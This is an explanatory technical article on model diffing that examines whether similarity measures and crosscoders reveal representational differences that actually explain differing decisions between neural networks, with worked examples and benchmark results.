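# Validating that representational differences between models explain differences in their decisions

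## What would it mean for a representational difference to explain a difference in decisions?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the layer's representation of that input. A final step, the output head, converts the last representation into a decision. A classifier's decision is a class label, while a language model's is either a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) or the response produced by choosing tokens one after another.

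Two networks can therefore differ both in their decisions and in how they represent the inputs. Many methods now describe representational differences in terms a person can understand. For example, Model 1 might have a direction in its activations that responds to barred tails, while Model 2 has no similar direction. This difference may or may not explain why the two models label some photographs differently, and finding out requires further tests.

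Researchers who compare architectures want such tests because equally accurate models can reach their answers in different ways. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared several pairs of image classifiers, some of them about equally accurate, and asked which aspects of a representation lead to different decisions. In AI safety, the pair is often a new model and its predecessor. According to *Model Diffing*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum where safety researchers publish, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic popularised the name "model diffing" for this work, by analogy with software review, where programmers look at what changed since the last version. Researchers hope to catch changes that nobody thought to test for. Standard evaluations miss those changes because they cover only the capabilities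 and dispositions their designers had in mind, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A list of internal differences helps here only if someone can tell which ones affect the model's behaviour.

### Representation, head and decision

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer. We can cut this chain anywhere. If h is everything before the cut and the head is everything after it, the output for an input x is head(h(x)). A cut just before the last layer is the easiest case to reason about because the head is very small.

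Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use a form of this that covers both ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. One function f turns the input into a vector f(x), another function g assigns a vector g(y) to every possible output y, and the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all outputs y′.

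Here f(x) is the representation, and the vectors g(y) make up the head. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is a score, and the exponentials turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Class labels are easy to compare, since they either match or don't. Probabilities need a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

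The KL divergence between two models' output distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical and grows when q gives little probability to outputs that are likely under p. Suppose one classifier puts 90% on "blue jay" and 10% on "bluebird" for a photograph, and another puts 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms (0.31 with the two models swapped, since the measure is not symmetric), although both models label the bird a blue jay. If the first model instead puts 51% on "blue jay" and the second 49%, with the rest on "bluebird", the divergence is below 0.001 but the labels differ. A representational difference can therefore shift the probabilities substantially without changing any labels, while a tiny shift near the boundary between two classes can change the label.

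### Dictionary learning

Comparing representations neuron by neuron gives a description too complicated for anyone to use. Most of the interpretable methods therefore start with dictionary learning, which approximates the activations with a smaller or sparser set of ingredients. Feed n images to a model and stack their activation vectors, each d numbers long, into a matrix A with n rows and d columns. Dictionary learning looks for two matrices such that

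A ≈ UW.

Each of the k rows of W is a direction in activation space. Each row of U corresponds to one image, and its entries are coefficients that specify how much of each direction goes into that image's activation vector. For example, if an image has a coefficient of 0.9 on the first direction, 0.2 on the second and 0 on the rest, its activation vector is roughly 0.9 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second.

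People name the directions by looking at the images with the largest coefficients. In one example, the top images for one direction all show the tail of a blue jay and those for another show sky, so Kondapaneni and colleagues call these concepts "bluejay tail" and "sky background". The second model has a good counterpart for the sky and a poor one for the tail. For language models, the usual tools are sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary with only a few entries active at a time, and crosscoders, which learn one such dictionary for two models together.

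UW only approximates A, and the head of the real network works on A, so whatever UW leaves out can still influence decisions. A label based on the top images is also a guess about what the direction responds to in other images.

### Existence, use and explanation

Suppose two hypothetical classifiers sort photographs into blue jays and bluebirds. Model 1's representation has three directions, for a barred tail (t), the jay's wing pattern (p) and open sky (s). Model 2's has only the directions for the wing pattern and the sky. Each direction's coefficient is 1 if its feature is visible and 0 otherwise. Model 1's head uses t as its score, and Model 2's head uses p + s. Both heads output "blue jay" when the score exceeds one half.

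| Photograph | t | p | s | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay in foliage | 1 | 1 | 0 | blue jay | blue jay |
| Bluebird in foliage | 0 | 0 | 0 | bluebird | bluebird |
| Blue jay, wings hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 | blue jay | bluebird |
| Bluebird against open sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | bluebird | blue jay |

Someone who reports that "the models differ in the barred-tail direction" could be making any of these claims:

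- **Existence:** Model 1 really has the direction and Model 2 really lacks it, so the report is no artefact of the comparison method.
- **Use:** Model 1's decisions depend on the direction.
- **Explanation:** the direction accounts for the photographs that the two models label differently.

These names are a way of ordering the evidence, chosen for the purpose here, and are not standard terms in the literature.

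The natural way to test whether a model uses a quantity is to change it inside the running model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to language models by removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the main task. In the bird example, setting t to zero changes both of Model 1's "blue jay" answers to "bluebird", so Model 1 uses the tail.

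To show that a representational difference explains a difference in decisions, we have to examine the cases where the models disagree. For the jay with hidden wings, deleting t makes Model 1 agree with Model 2, and adding t to Model 2's score makes Model 2 agree with Model 1, so the tail explains that disagreement. For the bluebird against the sky, t is already zero, so deleting it from Model 1 or adding it to Model 2's score changes nothing. That disagreement comes from the weight that Model 2's head puts on sky, which both models represent.

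If a test set contains 50 disagreements over hidden wings and 10 over bluebirds in the sky, the tail accounts for 50 of the 60. If the proportions are reversed, it accounts for 10, though neither model has changed. If the hidden-wing photographs are removed, it accounts for none, but an intervention on t would still show that Model 1 relies heavily on t, because it would flip Model 1's label on every jay in the foliage. Unlike the other two claims, a claim about explanation always concerns a pair of models on a particular set of inputs, and it is usually stated as a share of their disagreements.

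### Differences that the head does not use

If Model 1's head instead added p and s, as Model 2's does, the two models would give the same label to every photograph, even though Model 1 would still have the tail direction and Model 2 would still lack it.

A network's representation can change without changing its output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) add "nuisance neurons" to a trained network, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The output stays the same for every input, but the representation now includes whatever those neurons compute. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a smaller example. A network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle value. The first hidden value encodes i + j perfectly,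 and the output depends on i + j, but not through that hidden value. Showing that a concept is relevant to the task and that the model encodes it therefore doesn't show that the model uses that encoding.

Both of those examples were constructed, but there is evidence that training produces similar cases. Researchers often study what a representation contains by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property off the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties even from models that cannot use those properties for their task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares what probes can recover with what affects the output in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and keep a vector (also called a token) for each. The models were fine-tuned to count objects.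 Probes recovered the count accurately from the object tokens in the final layer, but transplanting those tokens between images had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same transplants had a strong effect. If that pattern is common, a comparison that ranks differences between models by how clearly they show up in the activations could put differences that don't affect decisions at the top.

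Philosophers have made the same distinction about brains. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in one area that never reaches other parts of the system would play no role in producing or explaining behaviour, and may not deserve to be called a representation.

### From decisions to representations, and back

A difference in decisions implies a difference in representations more reliably than the reverse. Klabunde and colleagues state that if two models produce dissimilar outputs, their representations must be dissimilar at some layer, unless differences in the final classification layer fully account for the gap. This is because identical classification layers return the same output for the same representation. The bluebird against the sky is an example of this exception, where the classification layers differ. Models with different representations, however, can still make the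 same decisions.

Two models' representations can differ by a harmless change of coordinates. If Model 2's vectors are a rotated or stretched copy of Model 1's and its head undoes the transformation, the models don't differ in substance. Nielsen and colleagues show that, within their class of models, representations can differ only by an invertible linear map if the two models assign identical probabilities to every output for every input and their vectors span the whole representation space.

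Two models can assign nearly identical probabilities even though their representations are not linear transformations of each other. The proof constructs such a pair. In the first model, the output vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ, and the representation of each input lies closest in angle to the vector of one particular output. The second model comes from shuffling the output vectors among the outputs and moving each cluster of inputs along with its output. For suitable shuffles, no linear map connects the two sets of representations. As ρ increases, both models become more certain of the same output for every input, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero, while the representations stay the same. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial dissimilarity between the representations of some similarly accurate classifiers that they trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, apparently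 through a similar mechanism. A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), shows that output vectors can differ too, by constructing two models with equal representations, dissimilar output vectors and a KL divergence of about 0.002.

Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network on images of handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, showed two elephants. An added constraint kept every predicted label in the training set unchanged. This shows that such a change is possible, but nothing in ordinary training favours it. The same paper suggests that the representations of trained networks are less arbitrary. In two-layer linear networks, the solutions most robust to random changes in the weights are exactly ones whose pattern of similarities between inputs follows from the training data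 alone. Training methods that favour small weights may also favour such solutions.

Agreement between models also depends on the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models can look alike on a set of inputs because the inputs are easy, yet differ on unusual ones. An internal difference that has no effect on one test set may have an effect on another, so "unused" means only "unused on these inputs".

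The asymmetry helps only a little in explaining a disagreement. It guarantees that the models differ in the representations or in the head, but it doesn't show which of their many differences is responsible.

### What a comparative explanation should provide

Kempf and colleagues found no established criteria for evaluating methods of model diffing. The position paper *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that existing comparisons of model versions are method-specific and that each leaves out something an explanation needs. Similarity measures can show where two versions diverge without showing that the divergence matters. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can find changed features that any further training might have changed. Interventions on activations identify causes, but in a form that an auditor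 cannot easily interpret.

Their alternative, comparative explainable AI (written Δ-XAI or XAI_Δ), aims to explain the change in behaviour. An investigator first chooses a behaviour, a metric for it and a threshold. In the paper's invented example, three successive versions of a model tell users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

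The paper then lists ten desiderata, several of which correspond to the claims above. An aligned measurement space (the same prompts and probes for both versions) and robustness to paraphrased prompts relate to existence. Causal verifiability, meaning that an intervention could prove the explanation wrong, relates to use. Contrastive relevance and specificity come closest to explanation. Contrastive relevance favours differences that accompany the change in behaviour over those that also appear when behaviour is stable. Specificity requires placebo controls, such as a fine-tuning run that leaves the behaviour unchanged. A difference that also appears after that run is probably generic drift. The remaining five (localisation in the architecture, practical levers for a fix, the moment of onset, traceability, calibrated claims) are mostly useful to the engineers and regulators who must act on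 the result.

The list is a proposal, and the paper's own example satisfies only part of it. Ciaperoni and colleagues compared a small language model (Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters and 24 layers) with a copy that had been fine-tuned and gave harmful medical advice as a result. On 15 prompts, the two models' representations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing that layer's output in the harmful copy with the original model's output moved the copy's answers closer to the original's. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this consistent with the layer mediating the change, which seems fair. But replacing a whole layer's output transfers every difference at that layer at once, so it can't show which difference is responsible.

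## Do similarity scores track differences in decisions?

Finding the layer where two models differ most, as in that last example, requires a way to measure how different two representations are. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, each of which takes two models' activations on the same inputs and returns a single number. If these scores tracked differences in the models' decisions, a low similarity score would be a good first sign that a representational difference matters. In practice, scores track behaviour fairly well in some settings and hardly at all in others, and it is easy to construct models whose similarity scores are high despite different decisions or low despite similar ones.

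### Three common measures

We feed the same n inputs to two models and collect the activations of one layer from each in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons. We then subtract each column's mean, so that each neuron's activations average zero.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks, is

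CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning perfectly similar. We can also compute it by taking the dot product of a model's activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives each model an n × n table of similarities between inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is high when inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

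Orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other and measuring the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The last norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes). If we first divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms, the distance lies between 0 (a perfect match) and 2.

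Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each model such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest CCA score is the average of these correlations. A popular variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original activations.

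All three measures are designed to be unaffected by some changes to a representation. For example, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a measure should not depend on it. CKA stays the same if we reorder the neurons, rotate or reflect the representation, scale it uniformly, or shift all the vectors by the same amount. The same is true of Procrustes distance if we centre and scale the matrices first. Plain CCA is also unaffected by any other invertible linear map, such as one that stretches a single direction.

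### Models that fool the scores

Suppose three models receive inputs with two independent standard normal features, x₁ and x₂. The models share one head, which answers "yes" if the first coordinate of the representation is positive and "no" otherwise. Model A represents an input as (x₁, x₂), model B as (x₁, 10·x₂) and model C as (x₁ − 0.2, x₂).

| Pair | CKA | Procrustes distance | Average CCA correlation | Inputs with different decisions |
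|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 | 0% |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.9% |

A and B always agree because the head reads only x₁. To see where the 0.71 comes from, divide the matrix products in the formula by n. With many inputs, XᵀX/n approaches a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1, YᵀY/n one with entries 1 and 100, and XᵀY/n one with entries 1 and 10. CKA is therefore

(1² + 10²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(1² + 100²)) = 101 / 141.4 ≈ 0.71.

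The second feature makes up half of A's variance and 99% of B's, so the two tables of similarities look quite different. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, whether or not the head uses them. The effect gets worse with more dimensions. If A had 100 independent coordinates of equal variance and B stretched one unused coordinate enormously, their CKA would approach 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a general construction of pairs of representations whose CKA tends to zero even though a linear map predicts one perfectly from the other.

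A and C, by contrast, get a perfect score on every measure but make different decisions on some inputs. The scores are perfect because subtracting the mean removes the shift of 0.2, which makes X and Y identical. But the head uses the original vectors, so the two models disagree whenever x₁ is between 0 and 0.2, which happens for about 7.9% of inputs. A reflected model, which represents inputs as (−x₁, x₂), also has a CKA of 1 with A but disagrees with it on every input.

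Ignoring shifts and reflections is reasonable because the next layer can undo them. If C's head used a threshold of −0.2 instead of 0, C would give exactly A's answers. But the scores compare only what comes before the head, so they can't show whether a network's head does compensate.

### Measuring the measures

Trained networks might rarely look like these examples. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed checking the measures against behaviour. It argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes.

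They started with two informal tests on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into vectors. CKA did better than PWCCA on one of these, which compared two 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random training seed. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer of one model was from any other layer in the same model. By this measure, changing the seed made more difference than moving several layers up or down, which seems wrong if the two networks have learned to do much the same thing.

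CKA did badly in the other test, which removed information from a representation. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components (directions ordered by how much variance they account for), starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They counted a measure as detecting the deletions once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds. For BERT's last layer, CKA detected the deletions only after 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes distance detected them at about 85% of components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

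The full benchmark replaces these thresholds with a correlation:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record its measured distance from the reference and the absolute difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if larger distances always go with larger differences in accuracy, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

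Ding and colleagues did this for several sets of BERT models and for 100 small image classifiers (ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their Spearman rank correlations. PWCCA has no values for images because there were fewer inputs than neurons.

| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer, training seed | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
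| BERT: deleted components, training seed | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS test set | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test set | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test set | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: layer, training seed | Probe on house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: training seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

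Procrustes distance ranks at or near the top in most rows, while CKA and PWCCA each do worse in some. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simplified case where two representations have the same main axes but different amounts of variance along them. Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CKA depends on the squares of the singular values, so the largest ones dominate, and CCA detects no difference.

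The high correlations in the table all involve probes. A probe's accuracy shows what a new classifier could extract from a layer, which can be very different from what the model itself uses, as the experiments on object counting showed. Correlations are lower in the other rows, which concern the fine-tuned models' own answers to unusual inputs. The most encouraging of these results is on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues in a sentence. The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary data but ranged from 0 to almost 60% on HANS. The distances partly predicted these differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances only from ordinary sentences. No measure predicted differences well on the antonym and numerical test sets or on the corrupted images.

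Differences in accuracy are also only a rough stand-in for differences in decisions. Two models that are each right 80% of the time could make the same mistakes, or they could disagree on 40% of the inputs.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items). It uses two methods to establish how similar two models should be.

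The first is grounding by prediction. The benchmark takes sets of ten models that differ only in their training seed and checks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in their outputs. One test uses the difference in accuracy, as Ding and colleagues did. Another compares outputs on each input, using the share of inputs that the two models label differently and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Of all the tests described here, this second one comes closest to measuring whether a score tracks differences in decisions.

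The second is grounding by design, where experimenters train groups of models that ought to differ and check whether a measure gives higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. Three of the tests work this way, with groups that differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue in the training data indicated the label, or how heavily the training inputs were altered. A fourth test checks whether the similarity between layers of one network falls with the distance between them.

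No measure ranked first in all three domains. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares an input's nearest neighbours in the two models, did best for images, although researchers seldom use it. Procrustes distance was in the top half in every domain. The results below come from one architecture and one dataset per domain, and give the correlation between the measured difference in representations and the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the outputs.

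| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Best of all 24 measures | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The relationship is real but weak, and choosing the best measure for each column after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it would be in practice. The negative value means that the BERT models PWCCA rated as more similar tended to differ more in their outputs. The correlation also depends on which behaviour is compared. For the same BERT models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in accuracy was −0.06.

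The test with artificial clues uses models that rely on different features of the input. For ResNet-18, CKA separated the groups of models perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 1.00. For BERT, CKA scored 0.38, and no measure scored above 0.64.

Small details of the calculation can change the result. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the matrices are first scaled to the same overall size. In the test with random labels on BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. Apparently the size of the activations carried much of the information about how the models had been trained, and scaling removed it.

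Klabunde and colleagues point out that grounding by prediction can't show whether a difference in outputs comes from the representations or from the classifier on top of them. They also looked only at the last hidden layer. The ranking of the measures also depends on what they are meant to detect. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well the measures separate families of models, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' tables of dissimilarities between inputs, did best. RSA did not stand out in ReSi.

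### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Researchers have shown that they can change similarity scores almost however they like while a network keeps working as before, so noise might not be the only reason the scores correlate loosely with differences in decisions.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when we copy a representation and move some of its points. Leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

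ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D,

where m is the average vector of the inputs that stayed put, s is the average squared length of all the vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions that the representation occupies. Suppose that only one input out of 10,000 stays put. After centring, this amounts to moving that one input far away from the rest. The first factor is then about 0.0001, so a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. If the weights of the next layer are at right angles to the direction of the shift, the shift has no effect on the output.

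They confirmed this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the last-hidden-layer vectors of one class in a direction that didn't cross any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and moved vectors dropped to almost zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

Davari and colleagues also changed the scores of whole networks. A common way to study a network is to draw a grid of the CKA between every pair of its layers. They retrained a classifier to make this grid match a target of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original accuracy was 85.9%. It fell to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them all look different. Networks trained to produce grids resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.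 In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had pushed part of one class away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

Accuracy is again an imperfect check, because a network can change its answers on many images and keep the same accuracy. Training the outputs to match makes this less likely, but the share of changed labels would have been better evidence. The carrot example is also artificial, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They are most worried about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

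Braun and colleagues explain why hidden representations can vary so much without changing the output. In their two-layer linear networks, the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is W₁x, so W₂ can undo any invertible change to W₁. They describe all the weights that solve a given task optimally, then take a random walk through them and compare the hidden representations along the way.

If similarity scores tracked function, pairs of networks that compute the same function should score higher than pairs that don't. When Braun and colleagues measured how well a linear map predicts one network's representation from the other's, same-function pairs scored only slightly higher on average. The kind of solution each network had mattered more. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever either network had an unconstrained solution, whether or not the functions matched. They were stable only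 when both networks had solutions that keep the weights or activations as small as possible. Even then, a solution with minimal weights and one with minimal activations were not perfectly similar when they computed the same function.

Robustness to random changes in the weights favours solutions of this kind, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't. The extra error from input noise depends on the size of the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every representation of the same function. The extra error from weight noise depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² (where X now holds the inputs as columns), so it penalises large hidden activations and large output weights. Simulations with a nonlinear network gave similar results. If ordinary training somewhat favours small weights, that could explain why the benchmark scores contain some information about behaviour, but not much.

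Newer studies report mixed results. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between CKA, averaged over all pairs of layers, and how models behave when they interact. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a functional test that connects the first part of one network to the second part of another through a learned map. It found that a variant of CKA could deviate significantly from the test's result. These findings are compatible, because a trend across many pairs of models can hold even when individual pairs depart from it substantially.

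### Choosing a measure for the question

One could still defend these measures, because what each one measures depends on which changes to a representation it ignores. CCA gives models A and B a perfect score, which is correct if we want to know whether both representations contain the same linearly readable information. CKA gives them 0.71, which is reasonable if we care about which inputs each model places close together.

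This reply seems right to me but incomplete, because researchers disagree about which changes a measure should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues describe the main dispute in their survey. Some researchers want measures to ignore every invertible linear map, since a following linear layer could reverse it. Others object that such maps affect training, and that a measure that ignores them fails when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, because it then treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. CKA avoids this failure, but *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is biased when inputs are scarce and can report spurious similarity.

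Nielsen and colleagues propose ignoring exactly those changes to a representation that leave the model's output probabilities the same. For their models, these are the invertible linear maps mentioned earlier. They also replace the KL divergence with a new distance between output distributions, built from log-probabilities. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, so a large dissimilarity guarantees a difference in the outputs. A validation needs this kind of link, but this one concerns log-probabilities, which can differ greatly between models that always choose the same label.

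A measure that leaves out the heads can't show whether two models make the same decisions with the heads they actually have. Comparing the outputs directly is easier, because class labels mean the same thing in both models and we don't have to decide which rotations or shifts to ignore. Comparing representations is useful when we want to know why the outputs differ, though a single similarity score is limited for that purpose too.

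### A score doesn't say what differs

Two more models, D and E, use the same head as model A. Model D keeps only the first feature, representing inputs as (x₁, 0), and makes the same decision as A on every input. Model E keeps only the second feature, representing inputs as (0, x₂). It gives every input the same answer, so it disagrees with A on half of them.

A's CKA with D is 0.71, and so is its CKA with E. Another measure wouldn't help if it also ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. It must give both pairs the same score because the two features have the same distribution. The score reflects how much is missing from the second model, but the decisions depend on which feature is missing. We have to compare the individual directions in the two representations to find out which one it is.

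## How can a comparison method report a difference that is not there?

Comparing two models direction by direction involves learning the directions, matching them across the models, and deciding when a model lacks one. A mistake in any of these steps can produce an artefact, a reported difference that comes from the comparison rather than the models. This has happened with crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024 to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that about two thirds of the concepts that one crosscoder attributed only to the fine-tuned model were also present in the original.

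### How a crosscoder labels a latent "chat-only"

A base model is trained only to continue text, and a chat model is the same network after fine-tuning on conversations. We feed both models the same text and record their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat. A crosscoder describes this pair of vectors with a long list of latents. Each latent j has one activation f_j, shared by both models, and two directions, b_j for the base model and c_j for the chat model.

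The encoder computes the activation from both vectors:

f_j = max(0, u_j·h_base + v_j·h_chat + t_j).

Training sets the vectors u_j and v_j and the number t_j. Two decoders then rebuild the activations of each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j b_j + constant, and h_chat ≈ Σ f_j c_j + constant.

Training makes these approximations as close as possible while keeping most latents inactive on any given input. The original crosscoder achieves this by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction errors:

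μ · Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖).

Here μ is the weight of the penalty. If the base model contains nothing like latent j, then b_j doesn't help to rebuild h_base, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions with a relative-norm score:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)).

The score is 1 if b_j is zero, 0 if c_j is zero, and ½ if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a latent "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

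A concept that exists only in the chat model should get a score close to 1, but Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can also give such a score to a concept that isn't unique to the chat model.

### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose that activations are single numbers, that a latent's activation is fixed at 1, and that the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With squared errors and a penalty weight of 0.8, training minimises

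(1 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + 0.8 · (c + b).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = 0.6, and the same step for b gives b = 0. The penalty reduces both decoders by 0.4, which brings the base decoder to zero. The score is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only although the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength. If the chat model's strength were 0.5, the decoders would be 0.1 and 0, and the score would still be 1 even though the two strengths, 0.5 and 0.4, are nearly equal.

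Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. It happens because the penalty adds the two lengths together. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end, penalises the length of the joined direction, √(b² + c²). In the first example, that penalty gives c ≈ 0.63 and b ≈ 0.25, for a score of 0.8. Adding the lengths pushes the shorter direction towards zero much faster. This is useful when the base model lacks the concept, but the same thing happens when the concept is merely weaker there.

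### Latent Decoupling

The L1 penalty can also split one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1, with an activation of 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 · (1 + 1) = 2. One chat-only latent and one base-only latent have a total penalty of 1 · (0 + 1) + 1 · (1 + 0) = 2 and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the loss is the same.

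A split arises most naturally when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different inputs. Suppose both models represent refusal when a character in a story declines an invitation, only the chat model represents it after a dangerous request, and only the base model represents it in some other kind of text. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for the overlap and one for each model's additional inputs. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, one for every case where the chat model represents refusal and one for every case where the base model does. The first latent would be labeled chat-only, which is correct for the dangerous requests but wrong for the stories, where both models represent refusal. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling.

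### Latent Scaling

To check a chat-only label, they ask how well the latent's chat direction explains the base model's activations if we may rescale it freely. This method, Latent Scaling, looks for the number β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j c_j − h_base‖²

over many inputs. The same calculation with h_chat gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat compares the two models. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, while a ratio near 1 means that the concept is about equally present in both models.

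In the first shrinkage example, f = 1 and c = 0.6, so β_base is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 and β_chat is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The ratio β_base/β_chat is 0.4, which matches the concept's relative strength in the base model.

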